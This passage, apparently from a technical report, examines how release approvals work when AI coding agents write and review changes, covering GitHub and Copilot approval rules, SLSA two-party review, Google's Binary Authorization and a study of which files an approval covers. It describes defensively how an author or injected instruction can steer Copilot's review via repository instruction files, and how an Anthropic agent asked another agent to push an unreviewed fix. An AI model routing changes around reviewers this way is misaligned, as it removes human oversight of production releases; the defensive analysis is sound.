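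A misspelling can also create an unprotected environment. GitHub's *Managing environments for deployment* explains that if a workflow refers to an environment that doesn't exist, GitHub creates it, normally with no protection rules or secrets. A job that names "prodution" instead of "production" would then run without waiting for a reviewer. If the team stored the production token in the correctly named environment, the release fails because the job can't read the token. The release succeeds without review if the token is stored where any job in the repository can read it. Deleting an environment is safer, because GitHub then fails any jobs waiting for approval to use it.

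Since March 2026, GitHub has let jobs use an environment's secrets without creating a deployment record (GitHub, 2026). The option is for teams that want only the secrets, but a list of deployments may no longer show every job that had access to production's credentials. The option is not available where a custom protection rule applies, so a team with an automated ticket check keeps the record.

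Smaller companies may not be able to afford the gate. On GitHub's Free, Pro and Team plans, required reviewers and waiting periods work only in public repositories. A company with private repositories needs the Enterprise plan to use them, or has to put the check on its own deployment server.

### Letting an agent decide

In both designs, approval can still come from a person even when a program enforces it. This matches wider practice in 2026. Barnes and colleagues found that agents in pipelines mostly work within approval processes that people govern. Repairnator, a research system, monitors builds for failures and proposes patches, but human reviewers decide whether to merge them. Commercial agents from GitHub, GitLab, Amazon and Google also leave merging under human control.

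Barnes and colleagues chose representative examples rather than doing a systematic review, so their finding can't be turned into a percentage of teams. Their evidence is also stronger for merging than for releasing. They point out that researchers have data on the code agents contribute to projects, but not on how organisations govern the releases that follow. A company could be letting an agent approve its own production releases without appearing in their evidence.

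They also expect the boundary to shift. A team might first let an agent write patches, later let it edit the pipeline's workflows, and then let it adjust the thresholds for a deployment. Each step can look reasonable on its own, but together they may move control of releases from human reviewers to the agent without anybody having decided that an agent should run the gate.

Baqar, Naqvi and Khanda (2025) propose making that decision openly in *AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines*. Their pipeline first gives a new version to a small share of users, which is called a canary release. An agent compares its errors and response times with those of the old version and recommends whether to promote it to everyone, pause or roll back. A policy engine, a program that applies written rules, then checks the recommendation. Some rules are absolute, such as a ban on promoting software with critical vulnerabilities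 or with an error rate more than 2% above the old version's. Otherwise, the agent may act without human approval if its confidence is at least 0.8. If its confidence is lower, or the code that makes the decision breaks, a person decides.

The possible results of this rule are also allow, ask and deny. The main difference from the insurer's rule is that the agent's confidence score replaces the approved ticket. The agent produces that score itself, so its permission depends on a record it writes. An agent that has misread the measurements may well be confident in its mistake. The absolute rules are more reliable because they can use security scans and monitoring data, which the agent doesn't write.

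Baqar and colleagues would grant this authority in four tiers. At T0 the agent only recommends, and at T1 it acts once a person approves. At T2 it acts alone within narrow limits, for example by rolling back a canary that receives no more than 20% of traffic. It may promote a version to all users only at T3, subject to continuous audit and a switch that turns the agent off. Allowing rollback before promotion seems right, because exposing every customer to a bad version is worse than losing some time by rolling back a good one.

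An agent is promoted from T0 to T1 after reaching 85% accuracy over 30 decisions, and from T1 to T2 after reaching 90% agreement with human approvers over 50 actions. To reach T3, it needs a 95% success rate and no policy violations over 100 deployments. That is a short trial for so much authority, because an agent that violates policy in 1% of deployments on average would still have about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of completing it without a violation, if violations occur independently.

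The policy engine can also adjust its confidence thresholds automatically, based on system load or the agent's past accuracy. That would give a program part of what Barnes and colleagues call control-plane authority. A team that adopted the proposal would do better to keep the thresholds fixed unless a person approves a change.

The evidence for the proposal is thin. Baqar and colleagues report an eight-week case study on the user-facing part of a web service, but the agent only reached T2, so it never had the authority to promote a version by itself. They describe the results as "anonymized/simulated", and the figures in their table differ from those in the text. The share of releases that caused a failure fell from 8.5% to 5.9% in the table, but from 9.8% to 6.1% in the text. They also report one blocked policy violation in the table and none in the text.

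## Who counts as an independent approver when an agent wrote the change

A production gate can confirm that somebody approved a change without establishing that the approver was independent of whoever made it. Suppose the developer at the web shop asks an agent to correct the delivery charge and then approves the agent's pull request. A check that the change was made and approved by different accounts would pass, because the agent's account made it and the developer's account approved it. But the developer both chose what the change should do and judged whether it was right, and nobody else reviewed it.

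A developer's review of a change she asked an agent to write still has some value, because she may spot a slip in the agent's code more easily than one in her own. She is much less likely to spot a mistake in her request. If she wrongly believes that delivery is free for orders above €30, she will ask the agent for that rule and be satisfied when she sees it. Her review also gives no protection against fraud or a stolen password, since whoever controls her account can both request a change and approve it.

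### Counting who could act alone

One way to compare arrangements is to count the people who could get a bad change into the main code on their own. The table assumes that human approvers read what they approve, that each person controls only their own account, and that nobody can switch off the approval rule.

| Arrangement | Accounts that make or approve the change | People who judge it | Who could push a bad change through alone |
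|---|---|---|---|
| A developer writes the change and a colleague approves it | 2 | 2 | Nobody |
| A developer asks an agent for the change and approves it herself | 2 | 1 | The developer |
| One agent writes the change and another agent approves it | 2 | 0 | Anyone who can steer both agents |
| A developer asks an agent for the change and a colleague approves it | 2 | 1, or 2 if the developer also reads it | Nobody |

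Independence depends on whether someone other than the requester has to agree. The number of accounts is the same in every row, so it doesn't measure independence.

Whether a second agent counts as an independent approver depends on who can influence both agents. A developer who writes the first agent's task and can also edit the second agent's instructions can get her own change approved. An outsider might do the same by hiding an instruction in a file that both agents read. Two agents built on the same model may also make the same mistake. Clinton claims that Anthropic's reviewing agents, which each have a narrow task, do not share biases and blind spots, but he offers no measurement of this.

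### GitHub's rule for the person who asked

GitHub closes the gap in the second row for its own coding agent. The requester can still click the approve button on a Copilot pull request, but if the repository requires approvals, the requester's does not count toward the required number and another reviewer must approve, as GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* explains.

GitHub already stops people from approving pull requests they open themselves. Its rule for Copilot in effect treats the person who asked for a change as its author, so a developer can't get around the older restriction by giving her work to Copilot. Any approvals the repository requires must come from her colleagues. If it requires none, she can review and merge Copilot's work alone.

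According to GitHub, Copilot's coding agent can't approve or merge pull requests, or mark its own drafts as ready for review.

The rule is harder to apply when Copilot runs on a schedule or in response to an event, because nobody asks for that particular change. GitHub attributes the pull request to the person who created the automation, who then can't approve it. This seems reasonable even if she set it up months ago and has forgotten it, since Copilot is still following her instructions.

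But the automation's creator may not be the person who shaped the change. Suppose a colleague has built an automation that asks Copilot to fix every newly reported bug, and the developer files a bug report saying that orders above €30 are being charged for delivery. Copilot then opens a pull request. As GitHub describes the rule, the colleague cannot approve it, despite knowing nothing about the change, but the developer can approve what she asked for. By default, GitHub ignores events from people without write access, which limits the problem to insiders. A team could prevent the remaining cases by agreeing that whoever reports a bug does not approve the automated fix.

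GitHub describes the rule only for Copilot. A team that runs another company's agent under an ordinary bot account would need its own way to record who requested each change and exclude that person's approval.

### When Copilot approves

Copilot can also review and comment on pull requests from people and agents. By default, these reviews don't count as approvals. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* describes an option, introduced in September 2026, that lets them count. Every review now includes an advisory assessment of whether the change is ready to approve. If administrators allow it, Copilot can also submit a formal approval that satisfies the approval rule just as a teammate's would.

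The feature is in public preview and off by default. An enterprise administrator can keep it off everywhere or let each organisation decide. An organisation can turn it on or off for all its repositories, enable it for some of them, or leave the choice to each repository's administrators, who can also choose which file paths Copilot may approve. If someone pushes new commits after Copilot approves, GitHub dismisses the approval, and the author can request another review.

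Letting Copilot's approval count toward a repository's required approvals can remove the need for a second person to review a change. In a repository that requires one approval, a developer can write a change, ask Copilot to review it, and merge it once Copilot approves. If the team uses continuous deployment, that approval may be the last decision before the change reaches customers.

Even so, there is a reasonable case for letting Copilot approve changes. Many changes don't deserve much of a colleague's time. A developer might wait until the next morning for someone to approve a spelling correction, and that person will probably approve it very quickly anyway. Copilot usually takes less than 30 seconds, according to GitHub, and isn't subject to fatigue after many reviews. An administrator can limit its approvals to files where a mistake would do little harm, which leaves colleagues more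 time for the payment code. Someone who maintains a project alone has no colleague to ask, so the alternative to an automated review may be no review at all.

The main objection is that the author can influence the reviewer. Copilot takes its review instructions from files in the repository, and it reads them from the branch that contains the proposed change rather than from the main code. GitHub says this lets a team try out new instructions before merging them. But it also means that a developer could remove delivery charges and, in the same pull request, add a line telling Copilot to treat the missing charges as intentional. An agent that writes the change could do this too, if someone has injected an instruction or if the agent decides that the line would be helpful.

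An administrator can reduce this risk by excluding instruction files from the paths that Copilot may approve. Copilot reads AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md, GEMINI.md and REVIEW.md, as well as its own instruction and skill folders, so the exclusions should cover all of these. The team should then check that a pull request with both permitted and excluded files waits for human approval.

The author can also choose between a cheaper review that looks for glaring problems and a deeper one. If Copilot objects, she can revise the change and ask again. A colleague who saw four versions of a suspicious change would become wary and could ask her why she wanted it, but Copilot does not see replies to its comments. The ability to retry matters most after a password theft, because the thief no longer needs a second person's account, only a version of the change that Copilot accepts.

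Copilot's approval probably adds the least assurance when Copilot also wrote the change. By default, Copilot code review checks the coding agent's work, and the agent tries to fix any problems found before completing a pull request. A formal approval from the same reviewer would therefore assess work that the agent had already revised to satisfy it. According to GitHub's description of the coding agent, a human must still review and merge its pull requests, but the September announcement makes no exception for them in its explanation of which approvals count. A team that wants to use both the coding agent and Copilot approvals should try them together on a harmless change before relying on either description.

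A team could require two approvals and let Copilot supply one, so that a human still reviews each change. That would add a check, but the developer would still have to wait for her colleague. The feature saves that wait only where the team is willing to do without a second human, so a team turning it on has to decide which files can be changed without one. Some organisations don't want to give up the second human's review. Guidance for developers at the UK's Ministry of Justice, for example, treats Copilot's comments as advisory and keeps the existing approval process.

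### Two trusted persons in SLSA

An open standard called SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is stricter. It is a project of the Open Source Security Foundation that lets people check how the software they use was produced. Its Source track, which covers code before it is built, has four levels in version 1.2. Level 1 requires a version control system, which keeps the history of the files. Level 2 adds a history that nobody can rewrite and a signed record of how each version came about. At Level 3 the system must enforce the organisation's own rules for changes, and at Level 4 it must also enforce review by two parties.

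SLSA Level 4 requires two or more "trusted persons" to agree to a change before it enters a protected branch. SLSA defines a trusted person as a human whom the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes, so Copilot can't be one, whatever settings the administrators have enabled. The two can be the person who uploaded the change and a reviewer, or two reviewers. They must have reviewed the final version, and their approval applies only to a particular repository and branch.

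The last row of the table is less straightforward under SLSA's wording than under GitHub's rule. If an agent uploads the change, the uploader is not a trusted person, so the plain reading is that two people must review it. The colleague is one, and the developer who requested the change can be the other, but only if she reviews the result. Counting her as the uploader because the agent acted for her is generous if she never read the code, since she agreed only to the idea of a change. An earlier SLSA text used the same logic, requiring one approval if the proposer was trusted and two if not. GitHub's rule ensures that the colleague approves, but it doesn't require the developer to read anything. A team aiming for Level 4 should have her review the agent's work before she asks her colleague to.

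SLSA version 1.2 has a separate category for automated accounts, called "trusted robots". A trusted robot is a program that the organisation authorises to act in explicitly defined contexts, and no single person can influence its identity or codebase. An organisation may give such a robot a permanent exception, for example to merge changes without two-person review. SLSA's examples are Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating the outside packages a project uses, and programs that move code between repositories. An earlier SLSA draft described a trusted robot as able to "propose and/or approve changes". Version 1.2 no longer has that wording, so an organisation can exempt a robot from review but can't use it as one of the two reviewers.

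It is less clear whether a coding agent could qualify as a trusted robot. An update tool follows a fixed program, so anyone who reviews changes to the program controls what the tool does. But a developer can determine a coding agent's output through her requests, without changing its code. The agent might therefore satisfy the definition, which mentions only identity and codebase, while giving one person a way around the two-person requirement. An organisation that wants to fulfil the purpose of Level 4 should not grant the exception to a general-purpose coding agent.

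SLSA's own threat analysis cautions against such exceptions. It recommends that two people review even the changes that robots write, without counting the robot as one of the two. It also gives an example relevant to Copilot's file-path setting, in which a team exempts documentation from review and an attacker submits a malicious program named help.md, which somebody later runs. Copilot would at least review such a file before approving it, but limiting its approvals to paths that look harmless does not guarantee that the files are harmless.

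Level 4 can show that two people agreed to a change, but not that either understood it. The working draft of SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* acknowledges that the standard does not currently address two trusted people who collude, a reviewer whom the author tricks, or a reviewer who approves without looking. An administrator might also remove the review requirement, push a change and then restore the requirement, so users of the software have to decide whether they trust the system that issues the Level 4 claim.

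SLSA had earlier postponed the requirement because the project could not agree on it. In an account of a working session on the Source track, SLSA (2025) called two-party review "the strongest control we have" against many threats to source code. Large companies often adopt it early, but a project with one maintainer may be unable to. SLSA made it the highest level so that small projects can reach the other three. It also suggests that reviewers focus on security rather than details such as variable names.

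### Why each agent needs its own identity

GitHub's rule and SLSA's requirement both depend on knowing which accounts belong to people and who can control the others. They stop working if an agent uses a person's account, because the agent can then approve changes in that person's name. Suppose two developers each let an agent work under their own account, and one agent opens a pull request that the other approves. The history shows a change by one person and an approval by another, so comparing names won't reveal that neither developer has seen the change.

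If ten developers can give tasks to a shared bot account and the system records only the bot's name, nobody can tell whose approval to exclude. SLSA advises tracking everyone who can both review changes and control a privileged bot, because they could submit a change from one account and approve it from the other. It suggests barring bots from contributing or reviewing, or requiring more human reviews when they do.

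An agent therefore needs an account that nobody else uses, a recorded link to the person who gave it the task, and no right to approve changes on a person's behalf. Clinton recommends giving every agent an identity with a single purpose and only the permissions needed for it. A single purpose makes unusual behaviour easier to notice, such as an edit to the delivery charge from an account meant only for updating packages. The same edit could look normal in the log of an account used for many kinds of work.

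Copilot's coding agent is a fairly good example of narrow permissions. It can push only to one branch, either a new one or that of a pull request where someone has asked for its help, and it can't run Git commands directly. Only people with write access to the repository can give it work, and GitHub never shows it comments from anyone else. GitHub also signs the agent's commits and links each one to the session log, so a reviewer can look up what the agent was trying to do. If someone misleads the agent, the result sits in a branch that a human still has to review, provided the team hasn't let unreviewed workflows run with valuable secrets.

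### Agents that can ask other agents

Narrow permissions did not stop a fault-finding agent at Anthropic from asking a second Claude agent to push a fix. The first agent sometimes writes code to correct a fault, but a separate system of agents and human reviewers is supposed to check the fix. Clinton mentions no change in the agent's permissions when the company upgraded its model, so comparing its access rights before and after the upgrade might have revealed nothing new.

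A human reviewer stopped the fix. Under the approval rules, the second agent would have been the author and the first agent the requester. A rule that excludes the requester's approval would have made no difference, because the first agent couldn't approve anything anyway. The reviewer was the only human involved in the decision, so if Anthropic had allowed a third agent to approve that kind of change, the fix could have gone in without any person deciding on it.

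An agent can act through any agent it can ask, and through any agent that one can ask in turn. Such chains can be longer than the one at Anthropic. Suppose one agent at the web shop can only read logs and post messages. It can message a coding agent, which can open a pull request and request a review from an automated reviewer whose approval counts. If another program then merges approved changes and the pipeline releases everything that enters the main code, the first agent can change production without write access to any code. A human should have to approve the change before its release, and no agent in the chain should be able to give that approval.

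GitHub restricts who may give Copilot work, and the web shop could add a similar protection by making its coding agent refuse requests from any account that lacks permission to change code. The log-reading agent could then describe the fault to a person, who would decide whether to ask for a fix. This would also make clear who requested the change, and therefore whose approval should not count.

Anthropic still allows its agents to talk to each other. Clinton reports that they now routinely do so on Slack, and recommends that agents coordinate in the same channels as people. Anthropic sends every tool call, automated approval and message between agents to its security monitoring system, which raises an alert when an agent misbehaves. Clinton compares the agents to a new type of insider threat, meaning a danger from someone who already has legitimate access. This monitoring helps people notice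 and trace a bad request, but an alert may arrive after the second agent has acted. Requiring human approval prevents the release in the meantime.

### Approval and accountability

Approving a change means deciding that it may go ahead. A program can do this in the sense that its output satisfies a rule, but it can't be accountable for the change. An accountable approver has to explain the decision later, put right any harm, and face the consequences of carelessness.

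A developer who asks Copilot for a correction is accountable for the request, even though GitHub doesn't count her approval, and the colleague who accepts the correction is accountable for accepting it. If Copilot approves the change instead, nobody is accountable for the acceptance unless the team names someone. The most sensible choice is whoever turned on automated approvals and chose the file paths, because that person decided in advance that Copilot's reviews would be good enough for those files.

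Clinton reports that an internal version of Anthropic's Claude Tag agent merges more than half of the company's code, while engineers set the aims and own the final approval. For code that Claude both reviews and merges, the company logs the reasons for each approval, and people check a sample weighted towards riskier changes. An engineer can therefore be accountable for an approval she did not make. That can work if she can see what the agent has approved, reverse it, and revoke its right to approve, because otherwise she would be blamed for approvals she could not control.

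Accountability also can't replace an independent approver, because it mostly takes effect after the change has done harm. If the web shop holds the developer accountable for the agent's work, she has a good reason to read it carefully. But she will still believe that delivery is free above €30, and a colleague might know that it isn't.

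## Tying an approval to the software that is released

Suppose the developer's colleague at the web shop knows that delivery is not free above €30. She gets the developer to correct the mistake and approves the pull request. She has approved only the source files, but customers will use a package that the pipeline builds from those files, running with settings that the shop may store elsewhere. If the files, the package or the settings change after her review, the shop can release something nobody approved, and its records will still show her approval.

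A developer can add a line to a pull request after it is approved but before it is merged. SLSA's remedy is for the system that stores the code to cancel approvals whenever anyone modifies the proposed change. After the merge, matching versions as the insurer's gate does ties the approval to the source files, but not to the software built from them.

### Building once

Building the same source twice can produce two different packages. Suppose the web shop builds on Monday for staging and again on Thursday for production, and the maker of an outside library publishes a new version on Wednesday. If the build fetches the newest version, production gets a library that nobody tested, even though the shop's own code hasn't changed. Farley (2007), in *The Deployment Pipeline*, argued against rebuilding at each stage partly because the later build might use a different library or a different version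 of the compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run. Humble and Farley (2010), in *Continuous delivery*, add the compiler's settings to these causes and report that they have seen bugs from each one reach production.

One rule is to build the package once, near the start of the pipeline, and use it everywhere. If the package passes its tests in staging, the pipeline promotes it, meaning it deploys the same package to the next environment instead of building a new one. The pipeline can record the package's digest at build time and check it at every later stage. A release manager who approves the digest of the package tested in staging approves that exact package, and the gate can block any other.

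A team could instead rebuild from the approved source and check that the digest matches, but it usually doesn't. In *It's Not Just Timestamps*, Solarin (2026) tried this on 2,000 GitHub repositories containing a Dockerfile, a recipe for building a container image (the package from which a container starts). Only 56% produced an image, and only 2.7% of those, about 30 repositories, produced an identical image when built again. Changes to the build setup raised that share to about 21%.

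Some of the remaining differences were harmless, such as leftover logs. Others came from recipes that don't fix the version of an outside package, the same problem the web shop has with its library. Both kinds change the digest, so a team comparing rebuilds would get many alarms and have to investigate each one. A company's own rebuilds may match more often than those from a sample of public repositories, some of which are probably abandoned.

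Solarin's figures also cast doubt on Humble and Farley's view that backing up old packages doesn't deserve much effort, because a team should be able to re-create them exactly from the source. Farley's earlier practice was safer. If his team needed a package it had deleted, it reran the whole pipeline, including the tests, from the old source.

The approval should identify the package by its digest, not by a tag. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers, accepts either. According to its documentation, a tag can move from one image to another, while a digest stays fixed. If the release manager approves the image tagged "basket-fix" and a later build is given the same tag, the gate could install the new image under the old approval.

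When a package is built only once, the same package has to run in staging and in production, so it can't contain the address of either database. Teams keep such settings in a separate file for each environment, and Humble and Farley recommend storing these files in version control like the code. Because the settings are outside the package, its digest doesn't cover them. If the web shop keeps its free-delivery threshold in the production settings, somebody can change the threshold without altering the approved package. Testing in staging won't reveal a mistake in the new threshold, because staging has its own file. An approval therefore needs to identify both the package and the version of the settings that will run with it.

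### Where the package came from

Comparing digests can confirm that staging and production have the same package, but it could be the wrong package. A developer might have built it from an unreviewed experimental branch. Provenance, the signed record of how the package was built, lets the gate trace it back to its source.

SLSA has a build track as well as a source track. Build Level 1 requires only that a provenance record exists, and anyone can easily forge it. At Level 2, a hosted build service must write and sign the record itself. At Level 3, the service must also stop builds from influencing one another and keep its signing key away from user-defined steps. Those steps can run almost any code, including a script or test that an agent has just written. If such a script could read the signing key, it could sign a false record of its own build.

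SLSA's list of threats pairs each way a package can depart from the reviewed source with a check on the provenance:

| What happened | What the gate compares |
|---|---|
| Somebody built from an unreviewed branch | The source version in the provenance with the history of the main code |
| Somebody built with an unusual compiler option | The build parameters with the expected ones |
| Somebody edited the code between fetching it and building it | The recorded source location with the official repository |
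| Somebody altered the package after the build | The package's digest with the digest in the provenance |
| Somebody edited the provenance | The signature with the build service's key |

The gate can make these comparisons only if somebody has recorded the expected values. SLSA suggests that changes to them should require authorisation, for example review by two parties.

Provenance is weakest against an attack on the build service. In the SolarWinds attack, the attackers compromised the company's build platform and made it add malicious code during each build. Closer source review would not have exposed that code, and promoting a single build would have carried the code from the test environments into production. SLSA claims only that its higher levels make such an attack harder. It also doesn't assess code quality, and it rates a package separately from its dependencies.

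### Google's check before a job starts

Google combines these pieces in a system called Binary Authorization for Borg. Borg is the software that assigns programs, which Google calls jobs, to Google's machines. Google says the system is meant to stop any one employee, or a thief with that employee's password, from reaching user data alone. Google last updated its description of the system in May 2024 and warns that its practices may have changed since.

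Most of Google's source code is in one repository, where at least one engineer other than the author must review and approve each change. The owners of a service must approve changes to it. Google concedes that it often lacks the same review for every change that external developers make to outside code.

Google then builds the approved code in a locked-down environment, separate from the employees who request the builds. The build system signs a record of the sources, dependencies and parameters it used and the digests of the files it produced. It packages the result as a container image, and an engineer asks Borg to run that image as a job.

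The service's owners write a policy that specifies which jobs may run under its service identity. By default, the policy has three requirements. Google must be able to trace the image back to readable source code, which it keeps for at least 18 months. The build must have used code from a specified place in the repository, which generally means that somebody reviewed it. Any configuration supplied at deployment, including individual command-line options, must have gone through the same review as code. At a company with this rule, nobody could change the web shop's delivery threshold by typing a different value into the release command. A value that the program later fetches from a database would need other protection.

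The policy is itself code, so changing it also requires review.

When the engineer submits the job, Borg's central controller uses Binary Authorization to check whether the job meets the policy. It does this before issuing the cryptographic certificate that the job uses to prove its identity to other services. If the job doesn't meet the policy, Borg doesn't start it, even if the person or program making the request is authorized to deploy the service.

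Many companies control only who may deploy, so a trusted operator can install any software. At Google, the operator needs the right to deploy, and the job must also comply with the policy. An agent that had acquired an operator's rights through a careless setting could therefore request a release, but it couldn't get credentials for code that nobody had reviewed.

A job that passed in January may not comply with a policy that the owners tightened in March, so Google compares running jobs with their current policies at least once a day. This check also finds jobs that engineers started through the emergency override. If a job fails, Google doesn't stop it but notifies the service's owners and leaves the repair to them, presumably because killing a live service automatically could do more harm than letting it run.

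Google applies fewer controls to development and quality-assurance jobs that have no access to sensitive data. The policy for these jobs might require only that the code be traceable, or it might turn the check off. Because the policy is attached to the job's identity rather than to the code, the same image can run with little or no checking in a test environment and undergo the full check in production. This works only if the test identity cannot reach sensitive data.

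Google also makes an exception for work it considers a poor fit for human review before deployment, notably iterative development of machine-learning code and high-frequency data analysis. A researcher may change such code many times a day, and waiting for a colleague each time would halt the work. Google says that alternative controls compensate for the missing review but doesn't specify them, so it is hard to judge how much protection remains, especially where the code trains models on people's data.

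All of this is Google's description of its own system. The description does not include how many releases the check has blocked or how many services have exceptions. Lees and Chuvakin (2025), in *How Google Does It*, write that Borg launches more than four billion containers a week, far too many for people to check by hand. Google says the system also automated many of the checks it used to do manually for the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

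Lees and Chuvakin explain that Google began by logging violations without blocking anything. This avoided disruption, but the operations team spent more time fixing problems than preventing them. For new projects, Google now typically logs violations only briefly before it starts blocking them. Lees and Chuvakin advise other companies to begin with a single rule, that production runs only packages signed by the trusted build system, and later to require more signatures, such as those of the vulnerability scanner and the testers. An attacker who takes over the scanner would still lack the other signatures. A web shop with one deployment server could adopt the first rule without building anything like Borg.

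### The files behind an approved file

Google can tie an approval to a package because its releases pass through one controlled path. Elsewhere, many approvals cover something smaller, such as a workflow file or an agent's proposed command. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (Hossen, October 2026) examines what these approvals do not cover.

Suppose the web shop's release manager approves a workflow file, `deploy.yml`. The workflow runs a script, `release.sh`, which reads the free-delivery threshold from `shop.json`. A colleague later edits `shop.json` and types 5 instead of 50. If the approval record contains only the digest of `deploy.yml`, the check passes because that file has not changed, and the released software gives free delivery on almost every order.

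Hossen calls the file that someone presents for approval the entrypoint. The authority set is the entrypoint plus every other repository file that the run's configuration leads it to read, directly or through another file. Here the set contains three files. A run may read fewer, for example if the script skips a step.

One digest can cover the whole set. For each file, the checker joins the path to the SHA-256 digest of the contents (SHA-256 is a standard way of computing digests), with a zero byte between them. It sorts these records by path, joins them with line breaks, and computes the digest of the result:

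```
record(file) = path + zero byte + SHA256(contents of file)

set digest   = SHA256( record(deploy.yml) + line break
                     + record(release.sh) + line break
                     + record(shop.json) )
```

Changing 50 to 5 changes the digest of `shop.json`, which changes its record and therefore the set digest. Including the paths means that renaming a file or swapping the contents of two files also changes the set digest. Sorting ensures that the same files always give the same digest, whatever order the checker finds them in.

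Some tools, such as Terraform (which creates cloud resources from descriptions in text files), load every file in a directory. Adding a file can then change the outcome even if the existing files stay the same, so the record must also include the directory's list of files.

Hossen compares four things an approval can be bound to, meaning four things whose content the record fixes. A manifest is a file that lists other files with their digests, and a commit is a saved snapshot of everything in the repository. For the web shop they work out as follows:

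| The approval is bound to | Somebody edits `shop.json` | Somebody edits an unrelated help page |
|---|---|---|
| `deploy.yml` alone | Still accepted | Still accepted |
| The set of three files | New approval needed | Still accepted |
| A manifest listing the three files | New approval needed | Still accepted |
| The whole commit | New approval needed | New approval needed |

Hossen calls a binding sound if it covers every file in the authority set, and exact if it also covers nothing else. Binding to `deploy.yml` alone isn't sound here, though it would be for a workflow that reads no other file. Binding to the commit is always sound but rarely exact. Binding to the set or the manifest can be both, provided the list of files is right. The manifest is a file in the repository, so people can review the list. If someone edits a listed file and updates the manifest to match, the check still fails,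 because the approval record contains the manifest's digest.

Hossen recommends binding an approval to a commit wherever a run can use one fixed snapshot, which is often easy. A GitHub deployment that waits for a reviewer is already linked to the commit that triggered it. If the job fetches that commit, later edits to the repository do not affect the release. Some workflows instead fetch a branch by name after the reviewer approves, and get whatever the branch contains by then.

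Tying an approval to a commit doesn't work if the approval should last, because the next commit would cancel it, however trivial the change. For example, developers often give a coding agent standing permission to run a certain command without asking each time. Hossen studied two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code, and found that their standing permissions match only the text of the command, not the contents of any file. A developer who gives an agent standing permission to run `release.sh` today has also allowed whatever `release.sh` contains next month, including the agent's own edits.

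Even a sound binding covers only files in the repository, not the contents of an outside package, the state of the cloud account or the machine that runs the job, so provenance is still needed. The run also has to use the same copy of the files that the checker verified. Otherwise someone can edit a file between the check and the run.

### How often the other files change

If people nearly always edited the entrypoint whenever they edited the files behind it, checking the entrypoint would be enough. To find out whether they do, Hossen collected 20 public repositories in which an entrypoint relies on other files. A search produced 141 candidate files, and Hossen drew up a set of files for 30 of them, then checked each set reference by reference. Eight sets needed no changes, 12 needed corrections, and Hossen dropped 10, mostly because they couldn't be completed. The final 20 sets have between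 2 and 44 files, with a median of 5.

Hossen then examined up to 500 commits from each repository, 5,251 in all. Of these, 542 changed at least one file in the authority set. The entrypoint stayed the same in 296 of them (54.6%), so a check on the entrypoint alone would not have detected those changes. These 296 were ordinary development commits from 15 of the 20 repositories.

The exact percentage is less certain than the general finding. One repository accounts for 130 of the 296 commits, and without it the share falls to 43.6%. Hossen's 95% interval, which allows for the small number of repositories, runs from 35.6% to 70.6%. The share also depends heavily on what the files do. The entrypoint stayed the same in 145 of the 184 commits where the files determined what a release installs, but in only 1 of the 24 where a program generates the workflow files, because people nearly always changed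 the generator as well.

Hossen also chose repositories whose entrypoints rely on other files, so the result doesn't show how common such entrypoints are. The study counts changed files, not misused approvals. A corrected comment in `shop.json` would count the same as a new delivery threshold, and Hossen didn't examine whether any approvals were outstanding when the files changed. The study does show that a team can't rely on the entrypoint changing whenever the release does.

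The extra work of closing the gap looks moderate. An approval bound to the authority set would have lapsed on 542 of the 5,251 commits, about one in ten, compared with 246 for an approval bound to the entrypoint. The 296 additional approval requests are for exactly the commits that the narrower check would have missed. Some teams would need new approvals much more often than others. For policy files, the set changed in 20 of 1,034 commits. For local actions, which are reusable workflow steps stored in the same repository, it changed in 131 of 277, so approvals would lapse on nearly half of those commits.

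### Asking the agent for the list

Someone has to specify which files belong to the set. The agent is an obvious candidate because it has read the repository and often already writes the description that the user approves. In June 2026, Hossen had Codex CLI and Claude Code each produce approval records for four tasks, eight times per task. Every repetition started from the same files and instructions. Hossen discarded two runs in which the agent had looked at an earlier reference list, which left 62 records.

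| Task | Files that belong in the record | Records covering all of them | Records with exactly those files | Different sets produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terraform deployment | 43 | 13 of 16 | 8 of 16 | 5 |
| Deployment with Helm, an installer for Kubernetes | 43 | 16 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 1 |
| Policy decision | 2 | 14 of 14 | 3 of 14 | 3 |
| Workflow step needing no other file | 1 | 16 of 16 | 13 of 16 | 3 |

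The agents computed 61 of the 62 digests correctly for the files they chose. In 59 records they included every file they should have, usually along with some they didn't need. The Helm row understates their accuracy, because in all 16 runs they listed the whole directory that Helm loads, while Hossen's reference list left out files there that don't affect the result. Counting the whole directory as correct raises the number of exact records from 24 to 40. Listing too many files is also a safer error than listing too few, since the result is some unnecessary approvals.

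The serious failures occurred in the Terraform task. Codex listed the same 43 files in all eight runs, while Claude Code listed four different sets across its eight runs. Two of Claude Code's records listed five workflow files and none of the 42 Terraform files, so a gate relying on either record would have accepted any later change to the cloud resources. In both of those runs, Claude Code's summary mentioned that the workflow uses Terraform.

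This is partly excusable because the agents had only part of the repository, without the file connecting the workflow to Terraform, so they had to infer the connection. But Codex did so every time. The study had only four tasks and set Codex's reasoning effort to none, so it isn't a ranking of the two products. The more useful result is that one agent, given identical files and instructions, chose different sets on different runs, so a team that got a good list once could infer little about the next one.

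The agents were no better at recognising when one file was enough. Hossen gave them a record with room for a single file and told them to object if the run depended on more. They objected in 44 of the 48 runs that depended on more than one file, but also in 15 of the 16 that didn't.

A gate that relies on the agent's list has the same weakness as one that relies on the agent's confidence score, because the agent supplies the evidence for its own permission. Hossen would have the gate compute the digest itself and check the agent's list against a better source. One such source is the deployment tool. Terraform, for example, can save a plan that includes the configuration it used, and later carry out that saved plan. A team can also maintain a manifest or cover whole directories. Directories are easy to list, but in two of the three tasks that needed several files, one relevant file was stored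 outside the directories that held the rest.

A manifest goes out of date when somebody adds a fourth file to the release and forgets to list it. The web shop could guard against this by copying only the listed files into an empty folder and running the release from there. If `release.sh` needs a file that isn't listed, the release stops with an error and somebody corrects the manifest. This wouldn't be safe for a Terraform directory, because Terraform may delete the resources that a missing file described, so there the manifest has to cover the whole directory.

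## Testing evidence that does not come from the builder

An approval can cover exactly the right files and still be based on weak evidence. At the web shop, the colleague approves a change partly because its tests pass. If an agent made the change, it may also have written those tests, and so supplied the evidence for its own work. This is like having the clerk who prepares a payment also sign the note confirming that the goods arrived.

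### How an agent's own tests can mislead

*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) calls the agent that writes the software "the builder" and gives three reasons not to rely on the builder's tests alone.

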